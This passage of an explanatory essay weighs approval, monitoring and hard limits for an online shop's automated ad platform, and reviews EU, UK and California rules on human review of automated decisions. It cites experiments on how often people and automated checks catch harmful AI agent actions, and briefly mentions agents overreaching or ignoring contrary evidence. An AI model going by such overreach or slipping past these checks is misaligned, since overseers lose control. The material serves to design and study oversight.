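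For every other decision, the shop should estimate how much it would lose before someone discovered an error. The loss depends on how fast it grows and how long it lasts. A worthless bid wastes about $42 before the next hourly reset. A fall in one campaign's conversion rate from 2% to 1.6% can cost about $3,500 because it takes so long to detect. The estimate should use the detection delay the shop expects, including weekends and holidays.

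The delay depends on whether the data would reveal the error. If the platform maximises orders and the shop cares about profit, more orders will never expose the problem. Someone also has to act on the evidence. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. (The sample included only failures, so it can't show how often agents noticed such evidence and recovered.) An accurate order book therefore protects the shop only if a named person compares it with the dashboard on a fixed day.

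Finally, a decision is better suited to human review when the reviewer knows something relevant that the platform doesn't. The manager may know that a supplier is late and the shop will run out of winter coats next week, which is a good reason to refuse more money for coat ads. Nobody at the shop has comparable knowledge about a three-cent change to a bid. Gaube and colleagues say that successful error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognise them, and whether her intervention works.

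A person should approve decisions that change the loop or affect rights, and serious actions that the shop can't undo, provided the approver has some way to recognise a bad one. Monitoring suits changes whose errors show up in independent data soon enough for someone to prevent most of the loss. The platform can make small, frequent changes within limits. It shouldn't make a decision if an error would be serious and neither the data nor a reviewer could reveal it, because none of these arrangements would help.

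### When approval pays for itself

If a decision is mainly about money, the shop can compare what approval saves with what it costs. Suppose a share p of the proposed actions is wrong. The reviewer notices a share d of the wrong ones, and stopping each one prevents a loss of L. Reviewing an action then saves p × d × L on average.

Each review costs c in working time and delay. The reviewer also wrongly stops a share f of the good actions, each worth G to the shop. Good actions make up 1 − p of the total, so these mistakes cost an average of (1 − p) × f × G per review. Approval pays when:

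p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

L covers only the loss that the review itself prevents. If a weekly check would stop the damage anyway, L is at most a week's loss, and a hard limit can reduce it further.

Suppose the platform submits a request to raise the shop's daily spending cap from $10,000 to $12,000. If the extra spending would bring in no orders and go unnoticed for ten days, L is $20,000. The manager spends 20 minutes on the request at $30 an hour, and the delay costs another $5, so c is $15. If 1% of such requests are wrong, and she refuses 3% of the good ones, each worth $100, the expected cost of review is $15 + 0.99 × 0.03 × $100, or about $18.

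The manager's detection rate is unknown, because nobody has measured how well people judge requests for a higher advertising budget. The rates in this table come from the experiments on permission requests from AI agents, so they are only illustrations.

| Detection rate (d) | Average saving per review, higher spending cap (L = $20,000) | Average saving per review, bid change (L = $50) | Smallest L at which approval pays, if the cost side is $18 |
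|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | $10 | 2.5 cents | $35,900 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $27 | 7 cents | $13,200 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants) | $119 | 30 cents | $3,000 |
| 100% (a perfect reviewer) | $200 | 50 cents | $1,800 |

For the spending cap, fatigue can make review cost more than it saves. A manager who catches 13.6% of bad requests saves the shop $27 per review, which is $9 more than the review costs. If fatigue lowers her catch rate to 5%, she saves only $10, and the shop loses $8 per review. The break-even catch rate is about 9%.

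Reviewing bid changes would cost more than it saves at any detection rate. Two minutes of an employee's time costs $1 at the same wage, and even a perfect reviewer would save only 50 cents per change. Reviewing all 240 daily changes would take eight hours and cost $240 in wages, but at a detection rate of 13.6% it would save only about $16.

If the same person handled the spending cap, approval fatigue from reviewing the bids would also make her more likely to approve a bad cap request.

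The result depends heavily on p, and the shop can't know p accurately for a request it sees twice a year. If one cap request in 20 is wrong instead of one in 100, even a reviewer who catches only 5% of the wrong ones saves $50 per review. At that detection rate, approval pays as long as more than about one request in 56 is wrong. When the platform does something new, the shop has no record from which to estimate p, so it should start with a pessimistic guess.

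The calculation can also be misleading if it treats related errors as independent. If all 240 bids on a given day are wrong because the platform has the wrong goal, the shop may waste $10,000 rather than $50. Reading individual bids is a poor way to find a bad goal, so the shop should apply the rule to the goal itself, where L is far larger and a person has to look only once.

An average loss also understates the harm of a ruinous one. For a shop that would go bankrupt after losing $200,000, that loss is more than ten times as bad as losing $20,000. The shop may reasonably pay for reviews that cost more than they save on average, or forbid the action.

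### How much review a reliability target requires

If the platform can tell which of its proposals are doubtful, the shop may be able to send only those to a reviewer, instead of every action of a given type. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on medical audits. Each of 16 AI systems read patients' records and answered questions such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also stated its confidence in each answer. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest would go to a clinician.

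If a share s of answers goes through automatically, a share a of those is correct, and the clinician gets a share h of the others right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

s × a + (1 − s) × h

The researchers chose each system's threshold using 375 cases and tested it on another 375. On the first set, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases for review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 sent fewer cases because its stated confidence better separated its correct answers from its wrong ones.

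Both arrangements ended up above the target because the test required the whole margin of error to lie above 76%. With Sonnet 5, 70.4% of answers went through automatically, and about 83.7% of those were correct. Assuming the clinicians got 90% of the rest right, the estimated reliability was 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 86%. For GPT-5.4, it was about 83%.

No clinician reviewed the cases, so the 90% clinician accuracy is an assumption, and the gap between the two systems depends on it. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians were always right, GPT-5.4 needed review of 27.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 25.6%. When they assumed 80% accuracy, the figures rose to 68.8% and 41.6%, so choosing the right cases for review matters more when reviewers are less accurate. At the original thresholds, Sonnet 5 would still have passed with clinicians who got 67.7% of their cases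 right, while GPT-5.4 needed 80.5%.

Other comparisons in the paper show why the exact percentages should not be relied on. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors, yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Each system used only a limited number of confidence values, so the available thresholds were sometimes far apart, and Qwen's nearest suitable threshold sent many more cases to review than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five values, and all of its cases had to be reviewed.

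Reviewers' accuracy also limits the reliability a company can ask for. With clinicians who were right 90% of the time, none of the arrangements could exceed 90% reliability, and a target of 85% required every system to send more than 90% of its cases for review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also examines how the threshold and the amount of available review affect results, but it deliberately assumes that reviewers are always right. A company that planned its staffing on that assumption would probably hire too few reviewers or expect too much of them.

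Requiring approval only for selected proposals can be worthwhile even when requiring it for all of them isn't. Suppose 1% of a type of proposal is wrong and each wrong one costs $4,000. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the wrong proposals, each review saves about $5 on average, far less than the $18 it costs. If the platform marks 10% of proposals as doubtful, including half of the wrong ones, then 5% of the marked proposals are wrong. Reviewing a marked proposal saves about $27 on average, which is more than the review costs.

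But a platform can report high confidence in a wrong decision. In the double-counting example, the campaign's figures look unusually strong, so nothing prompts the platform to mark the budget move as doubtful. The shop can use the platform's confidence to choose which routine proposals a person reviews, but a person should always review changes to the goal, data or limits.

### The shop's decisions, sorted

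| Decision | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for one campaign | Limit-setting | A bad bid usually wastes about $42, and no reviewer knows more than the platform about a small change |
| Budget split between campaigns | Monitoring | The order book can reveal a bad move within days, and the shop can reverse it |
| Ad text | Approval | Customers may act on a false claim, and an employee can check it against the facts |
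| Audience | Approval | The change may exclude a group of people, and the platform then gets no fresh data about them |
| Product price | Approval | The change affects every buyer, and the manager knows about costs and stock |
| Definition of a conversion | Approval | It changes the goal |
| Order tracking | Approval for edits, monitoring for faults | It changes the data, and tracking can break without anyone proposing a change |
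| Spending cap | Approval | It changes the limit |
| Provider's default settings | Monitoring, with approval where the shop can keep a feature off | The provider doesn't ask before it changes a default |

Under this arrangement, checking the ads takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a week, and the other approvals are occasional. Approving every bid would take 56 hours a week.

**The budget split** can probably go ahead without daily approval, even though it directs up to $10,000 a day. In the double-counting example, the bad move loses the shop 56 orders a week, which would cost $2,800 to replace. If someone compares the platform's order counts with the order book every Monday, the loss should stop at about that amount. With that check in place and a detection rate of 13.6%, approving each day's split would save about $4 per review, well below the $18 each review costs. The Monday comparison would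 also find the double counting in a week when the platform moved no money. An unusually large move, such as half the budget going to one campaign, could still wait for the manager, because she would rarely have to review one.

**Ad text** is a closer call on money alone. Suppose a false claim forces the shop to refund a week's 140 orders at $80 each, or $11,200. With the same error rate and a detection rate of 13.6%, a review saves $15 on average. It costs about $13, including 20 minutes of work and the occasional good ad wrongly refused. The harm to misled customers is a further reason to require a person's approval. An employee with the product specifications should also judge more accurately than a tester looking at an unfamiliar command.

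With Google's AI Max, the shop can't check every ad in advance, so it has to decide whether to switch text generation on at all. It should leave the feature off for any product where a false claim could injure somebody.

A large retailer would probably disagree about **product prices**. If its platform changes 5,000 prices a day, the person approving them will soon be as tired as someone approving bids, and a minimum and maximum price for each product would protect the retailer better. The small shop receives few proposals, and its manager may know that a cheaper delivery is due on Thursday. The shop could let the platform change prices within a narrow range and send only larger changes to her for approval.

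Raising the **spending cap** should still require the manager's approval, even though approval loses money if she catches only 5% of bad requests. The main reason is that if the platform could raise its own cap, the cap would no longer limit the damage from its other mistakes. She may also catch more than 5%, because she can look at a cap request on its own, when she isn't tired from other approvals, and the true error rate may well be above 1%. If she has no time to consider a request, the shop should leave the cap where it is.

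These choices aren't permanent, but a long series of approvals is weak evidence that a decision no longer needs a person. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach. If the manager rejects newsletter sign-ups as a goal, for example, the platform shouldn't propose account registrations the next day.

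### Approving more, or leaving more to software

Some people want a person to approve every consequential act. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Choudhuri and colleagues in which developers wanted clear limits on an AI's authority and human control over consequential decisions. Supporters of this view can fairly point out that consequential acts are rarer, so approving them is less likely to cause fatigue, and that reviewers seem to examine large decisions more carefully. A company also seldom knows in advance how often a new system will be wrong.

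Yan's experiment gives them another argument. Salerno and colleagues report that some participants wrote rules in advance about the consequences they would accept. These rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having an AI model review it. Sorting decisions in advance takes the same kind of foresight, so the shop's table may contain mistakes that someone would have noticed when a real proposal arrived. But Yan's participants planned for a single simulated day with an unfamiliar assistant, while the shop can revise its table after every surprise. They also had only 18 actions to approve, so approving each one was practical.

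It is hard to decide which decisions are consequential. No single bid matters much, but the shop spends $10,000 a day on bids. If the shop treats every bid as consequential because of that total, its approver will be too busy to examine any of them properly. A person should instead approve the goal and limits that govern the bids.

Others would hand most approvals to automated checks. Anthropic reports that, beyond the test with the seeded command, its check matched or outperformed human approval when its own staff and outside security testers attacked it. If a check caught 89% of bad cap requests, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, it would save $178 per request before any running costs or false alarms. About 0.11% of requests would still be wrong. If a person then caught 5% of those, as the testers did, that would save only about another $1 per request, so human approval after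 the check wouldn't be worth $18.

The software developer Simon Willison points out that the same result leaves 11% of harmful actions unblocked, which could be a serious problem if each one deletes a customer's records. An automated check can also compare a bid with a fixed maximum, but it can't account for the owner's preference for keeping $2,000 a day in the bank over growing faster unless somebody has specified it. Automated checks therefore make most sense for frequent actions with clear rules. The shop's owner still has to choose those rules and set the business's goals.

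### When approval makes a bad system look acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, raises a more basic objection. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world on algorithms that help officials make decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a specific prediction or decision, which is close to approval. He concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.

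Requiring an official to review an algorithm's decisions can be worse than having no policy if she can't reliably catch its mistakes. The requirement can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate without making it safer, so an agency may adopt one that it would otherwise have had to reject. If the official then misses a mistake, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame her.

Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it was approved. Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms altogether, or simply to remove the person and let the algorithm decide. But if an algorithm violates fundamental rights, is badly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy,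 the agency shouldn't use it even with a person in the loop.

This would delay some useful systems, and the delay would harm people too. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Rejecting an algorithm because its human reviewer catches few errors could leave people with even worse decisions. An agency would need to compare the combination of algorithm and reviewer with the way officials decide now.

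Green says that much of his analysis also applies outside government. An online shop doesn't have a government's power over people and can't hold a public review of every setting, but it can ask his questions in the same order. Suppose the platform offers to charge each customer as much as it predicts she will pay, including higher prices for people who seem desperate. The shop's assistant could approve every price and might catch the occasional wrong prediction, but the shop would still be exploiting desperate customers when the predictions were right. It should therefore decide whether it is willing to do that before it decides who approves the prices.

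## Decisions the law reserves for people

The law requires a company to involve a person in some decisions, whatever the cost calculation shows. Whether this duty applies depends mostly on whom the performance data describe. Data about an advertising campaign rarely trigger it, but data about a worker, borrower or seller may, because software that acts on them can take away someone's income or refuse them a loan.

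The law's limits on automated decisions can still apply to advertising. In guidance revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that showing fashion ads to women in a particular age group in Brussels would not normally affect them significantly. Repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty might, and so might personalized prices high enough to stop someone from buying. The shop may therefore have a legal as well as a moral reason not to charge desperate customers more. If it used its platform to advertise jobs, it could also fall under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, which cover systems that target job ads.

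For a clearer case, suppose a delivery platform's customers give each delivery one to five stars, and the platform suspends any courier whose average over her last 100 deliveries falls below 4.6. It suspends about 50 couriers a week. One of them had an average of 4.7 until a restaurant packed the wrong food for ten of her deliveries and each of those customers gave her one star. Her other 90 ratings still average 4.7, so her average is now 4.33. The platform calculated her average correctly, but the ten one-star ratings are about the restaurant's mistake.

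### Decisions that software makes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied throughout the EU since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Suspending a courier almost certainly has such an effect, because she can't earn until the platform lets her back. The company that decides why and how to use her data must comply. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a seller who trades under her own name can rely on it, but a limited company can't.

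A company may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. The delivery platform could therefore have a person decide each suspension or, if an exception applied, suspend couriers automatically and review cases on request. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception, so a company that relies on it should check the current wording.

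A company can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to another firm. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender turned her down. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU judges reasoned that a narrower reading of the law would leave a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

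The Court didn't say how much reliance counts as "strongly". But if the delivery platform bought reliability scores from another company and suspended nearly everyone with a low score, the seller could also be making decisions under Article 22.

A company can also claim that a person made a decision when she only confirmed the software's choice. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and a lower court in Amsterdam accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had made those decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the staff's involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't shown the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and the drivers never got a chance to give their side. In a companion ruling, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles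 in automated decisions.

These rulings come from one Dutch court, so courts elsewhere needn't follow them, but they fit the 2018 guidance, which requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. If the courier's reviewer saw only "4.33, below 4.6" and clicked "confirm", the platform would struggle to show that she had made the decision herself.

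### A person must suspend the courier

Delivery platforms in the EU face a stricter rule under *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a courier's account "shall be taken by a human being". The rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and it protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. It also covers "any other decision of equivalent detriment", which might include leaving a courier's account open but sending her almost no orders.

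The platform must give the courier written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person who can discuss them with her. If she asks for a review, she must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or compensate her if it can't. If she asks for a review ten days after the decision, the reply may not be due until day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting an unlawful suspension. A platform that looks for mistakes only after a complaint may therefore miss that deadline.

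The rights to reasons and review don't cover couriers who legally count as "business users", roughly those who sell their services to consumers through the platform. A person must still make any decision to suspend these couriers. A separate EU regulation from 2019 gives business users, including sellers on online marketplaces, a right to reasons and, on all but small platforms, an internal complaints procedure.

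The European Union directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee these systems, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for overriding a decision. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. If it finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent more such decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. Data protection authorities can fine platforms that breach the oversight and review rules up to the GDPR's highest limit, €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

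EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that in late November eight governments, including Germany's, hadn't published a draft, and France's labour minister had admitted that France would be late.

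The delay matters because a courier generally can't sue a private company by relying on the directive itself. In Italy she can rely on the new national law, but in Germany she still depends mainly on the GDPR and existing employment law. The European Commission can sue governments that miss the deadline, but that could take years and wouldn't get her account back in the meantime.

### The AI Act's stop button

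Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate workers, decide whether to end their contracts, or assess people's creditworthiness. A model that learns to predict which couriers will attract complaints is probably an AI system under the Act, but a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as "suspend below 4.6", probably isn't.

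The company that develops the system must design it so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

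Article 14 generally requires that people can monitor the system and intervene, not that they approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with some exemptions for police and border authorities). So the AI Act alone wouldn't require a person to approve the courier's suspension.

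These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The rules for the Act's list of high-risk uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Employment is in the December 2027 group (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

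### Britain and California

The UK has moved towards human review after a decision is made. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Companies may now let software make significant decisions alone in most cases, as long as they tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

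In British law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. Under these rules, a British platform could suspend the courier automatically at midnight, provided a person was available to reconsider the case when she objected.

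California's governor signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, from 1 July 2027 the law will prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. (National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the date as 1 January, but other accounts agree on July.) An employer that relies "primarily" on the system must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably argue about its meaning in court.

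In an example from National Law Review, software flags an employee as often absent, but a person checks the file and finds that he was on protected leave. The employer can't use the software's result to discipline him. But the law also lets a reviewer corroborate a result with the same data the system used. A reviewer who checked the courier's average against the 100 ratings would confirm 4.33 and never learn about the restaurant.

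California's law probably won't protect most couriers, because the big delivery apps there mostly use contractors. A broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

| Law | Who must act | When a person must be involved | What makes the involvement real | Status in December 2026 |
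|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The company that controls the data | Before the decision, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | Authority and competence to change the decision; all the relevant data | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform, under national law | Before a suspension, and again if the courier asks for a review | Competence, training, authority to override; protection from dismissal | Four states met the deadline |
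| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's provider and the company using it | While the system runs, usually without approving each decision | Understanding of the system; power to reverse its output or stop it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Act of 2025 | The company that controls the data | Usually afterwards, on request | "Meaningful" involvement, considering the extent of profiling | In force |
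| California's SB 947 | The employer | Before discipline or dismissal | Corroboration from the system's data or other records | Applies from July 2027 |

### What makes the reviewer's part real

These laws include fairly little about how well a reviewer has to perform. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither EU law deals adequately with the quality of oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more practical advice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explicitly offers no legal interpretation, but it explains how a formal right to override a system can become useless in practice.

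The paper adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Three resemble those for the shop's approver: a means of intervening, the right information and the freedom to overrule the system. The fourth is that the reviewer's intentions must fit her role. The courier's reviewer must be trying to treat the courier fairly, which is hard if her target is to clear 50 suspensions by Friday.

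Managers can defeat the last two conditions without changing the software. EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups for different levels of help. Advisers could officially override it, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits. Many processed the demands without a proper review, because their targets rewarded volume.

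Employees may also favour their employer without an explicit target. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, summarised by EDPS, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the AI reduced bias and another didn't. The professionals did not favour the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer at a delivery platform could have every formal power and still side with the rating system if she believed the company wanted low-rated couriers gone.

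A company can also write a policy that meets all four conditions and then ignore it. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may put a person "in the loop" who in practice has little time, information or authority. The platform can partly check for this with arithmetic. If a proper look at the ratings, delivery times and restaurant records takes 15 minutes, 50 suspensions a week need 12.5 hours of review, so a platform that allows two hours can't be reviewing every case properly.

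Regulators will have to decide how much proof of effective oversight to require. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests for Article 14, from checklists to experiments that measure whether the oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer has an override button and a training certificate, but would need an experiment to find out how often the reviewer presses the button when she should. Standards for these tests were still being developed when the paper appeared.

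### When the reviewer misses the error

These laws rest partly on the assumption that a competent reviewer with enough authority will correct the software's mistakes. The experiments give little support for that, since even people who could refuse each action often let bad ones through. Article 14's emphasis on awareness of automation bias looks especially weak, because Skitka's students still missed events after learning about the bias.

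Suppose five of the 50 weekly suspensions are wrong, or 260 a year. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of them, the rate for Anthropic's testers, would prevent about 35 and miss 225. At 59.6%, the rate for Yan's participants, she would still miss 105. Reviewing suspensions is different from approving an AI agent's actions, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

Supporters of these laws can reply that requiring a person's involvement can not only catch errors beforehand but also secure an explanation, an appeal and a person who is responsible for the decision. The courier knows about the ten wrong orders, and once she learns that those ratings caused her suspension, she can send in the customers' messages about them. Whoever reviews her appeal then has evidence that the first reviewer never saw. If half of the 225 wrongly suspended couriers appealed, and the platform corrected 60% of those cases,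 appeals would reverse about 67 suspensions, nearly twice as many as the first review prevented.

Those appeal rates are invented, and the benefit depends on how good the explanation is. A courier told only "Your rating was too low" wouldn't know which evidence to send. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a bare formula isn't enough.

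Appeals also come too late for some people. Human Rights Watch cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A courier with those hours and pay earns under €252 a week and can't easily wait two weeks for an answer. This is a good reason to require that a person review each suspension before it takes effect, even if the reviewer catches only some of the errors.

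If a person is meaningfully involved in the original decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, and the courier loses the article's specific right to contest the result. A platform could hire a reviewer who met the legal standard but still missed most errors, and the courier would be less able to challenge them. The European Union directive avoids this problem for platform workers because its rights to an explanation and a review cover both automated decisions and those that software only supports.

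Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation. If the courier's reviewer had 30 seconds and a screen showing only the average, disciplining her afterwards wouldn't make the next suspension fairer. The directive requires the platform to prevent a repeat. If the platform stopped counting one-star ratings for food the restaurant had packed wrongly, couriers wouldn't lose their accounts over them, even when the reviewer was in a hurry.

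## Limits that hold when nobody is watching

A delivery platform that doesn't count ratings for a restaurant's mistakes protects its couriers at all hours. The shop needs similar protection for its bids, because its platform changes them around the clock and an employee who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128. Software has to keep losses small during those hours, and the strongest protection is a hard limit enforced by software outside the optimiser.

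### The morning Meta's cost caps failed

Advertisers on Meta can set a cost cap, which is the most they will pay for a result (such as $20.80 per order), and a daily budget, which is the most they will spend in a day. Meta can find only so many orders at the capped price, so the cap usually keeps spending well below the budget. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch* reports that a daily budget could be 10 to 20 times what an advertiser planned to spend, so that the ads would keep running if a celebrity praised the product.

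Early on Sunday 23 April 2023, cost caps stopped working on Meta's ad platform. One advertiser usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday and would have looked into a bill of $5,000. But his daily budget was $50,000, and Meta's rules at the time let it exceed that by 25%, to $62,500. When he checked his phone at 9 a.m., the account had spent $60,000 that morning and brought almost no visits to his website.

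AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn't) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a woman who sells homemade clothes and usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday. She lost $12,500 on a budget of $10,000. Meta pointed out to advertisers that their accounts had spent only 125% of their budgets, as its rules allowed. The budgets had worked as designed, but advertisers had set them assuming the cost caps would never fail.

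Reports of the fault conflict. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* reports that companies with cost caps were not affected. AdExchanger linked the failure to accounts that had switched on a feature that sends people from websites to apps, so cost caps may have held in some accounts and failed in others. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*, Meta blamed "a technical issue in our automated systems" but didn't mention cost caps.

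Refunds were slow and uneven. Meta sent affected accounts no alert and considered each claim separately. Agency executives told AdExchanger that they expected to get back half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as credit for more ads. Meanwhile, the clothes seller was borrowing to cover the gap. After an outage in February 2024, advertisers again complained that campaigns had overspent their budgets and ignored cost caps. Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’* warned them that refunds weren't guaranteed. An advertiser shouldn't count on a refund when it works out how much it could lose.

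The shop normally spends $10,000 a day. If its cost control fails, it could spend $40,000 more than normal under a daily cap of $50,000, or $2,000 more under a cap of $12,000. If the platform may overshoot the cap by 25%, those figures rise to $52,500 and $5,000. The ordinary $10,000 is also at risk, because ads bought during a failure may bring in no orders. An hourly cap would limit the whole loss if someone stopped the platform early. The shop normally spends about $417 an hour, so with a cap of $1,000 an hour, stopping the platform after three hours would limit the loss to $3,000.

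A low cap can also lose the shop money. Suppose each order earns the shop $80 before advertising, or $30 after it, and on an unusually good day the shop could spend $20,000 at its usual advertising cost per order. The $12,000 cap would lose it 160 orders and $4,800 in profit. In a total failure, the low cap would save $38,000 compared with the high one. On average, then, the low cap saves money only if the shop has fewer than about eight such days for every failure. But the shop can avoid most of the missed profit by alerting the manager when spending passes $10,000, so that she can raise the cap for the day. She can also absorb a missed gain of $4,800 more easily than a $40,000 bill.

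Meta ran both the cost caps and the system that bought the ads, so a fault at Meta could affect both. The shop should keep at least one limit outside Meta's systems. A small program on the shop's own computer could read the day's spending every few minutes and pause all campaigns at $12,000. A low limit on the payment card is simpler, though the shop might still owe money for ads that had already run.

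### Six controls for the shop

A cap limits how much the platform can spend, but the platform could still waste all $12,000. The other controls limit how quickly a mistake grows, how many campaigns it reaches or how long it lasts. The thresholds here are examples.

| Control | What triggers it | What it bounds | What a false trigger costs | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $1,000 in an hour or $12,000 in a day | Money lost in that period | Missed orders on a busy day | The manager |
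| Limit on size and speed | A bid rise of more than 10% in an hour or 30% in a day | How far a bid can climb before someone looks | A slow response to real demand | The manager, on the analyst's advice |
| Staged release | Any new method or setting meant for all ten campaigns | Spending at risk: $1,000 a day instead of $10,000 | A good change reaches nine campaigns late | The analyst may lengthen a stage; only the manager may shorten it |
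| Automatic return to the last good state | Fewer than 150 orders a day in the shop's own books | How long a bad setting lasts | The loss of a good setting | The manager, who also chooses the saved state |
| Pause when data are missing | No update from order tracking for two hours | The number of changes based on bad data | Bids that are out of date | The manager, on the advice of whoever maintains the tracking |
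| Stop switch | Any employee, or software when another limit fails | All further losses from the platform | About eight orders an hour if the ads stop too | Anyone may stop the platform; only the manager may restart it |

The hourly limit on bids shows why the size and speed of change need separate limits. With only a 10% hourly limit, 24 rises in a row would take a $1 bid to $9.85 in a day. Adding the 30% daily limit would keep the bid to $2.20 after three days. The daily limit applies only to rises because it would slow down corrections. If falls were also limited to 30% a day, the $2.20 bid would take more than two days to return to $1. Bids that fall too far can lose orders, so the shop may want a minimum bid.

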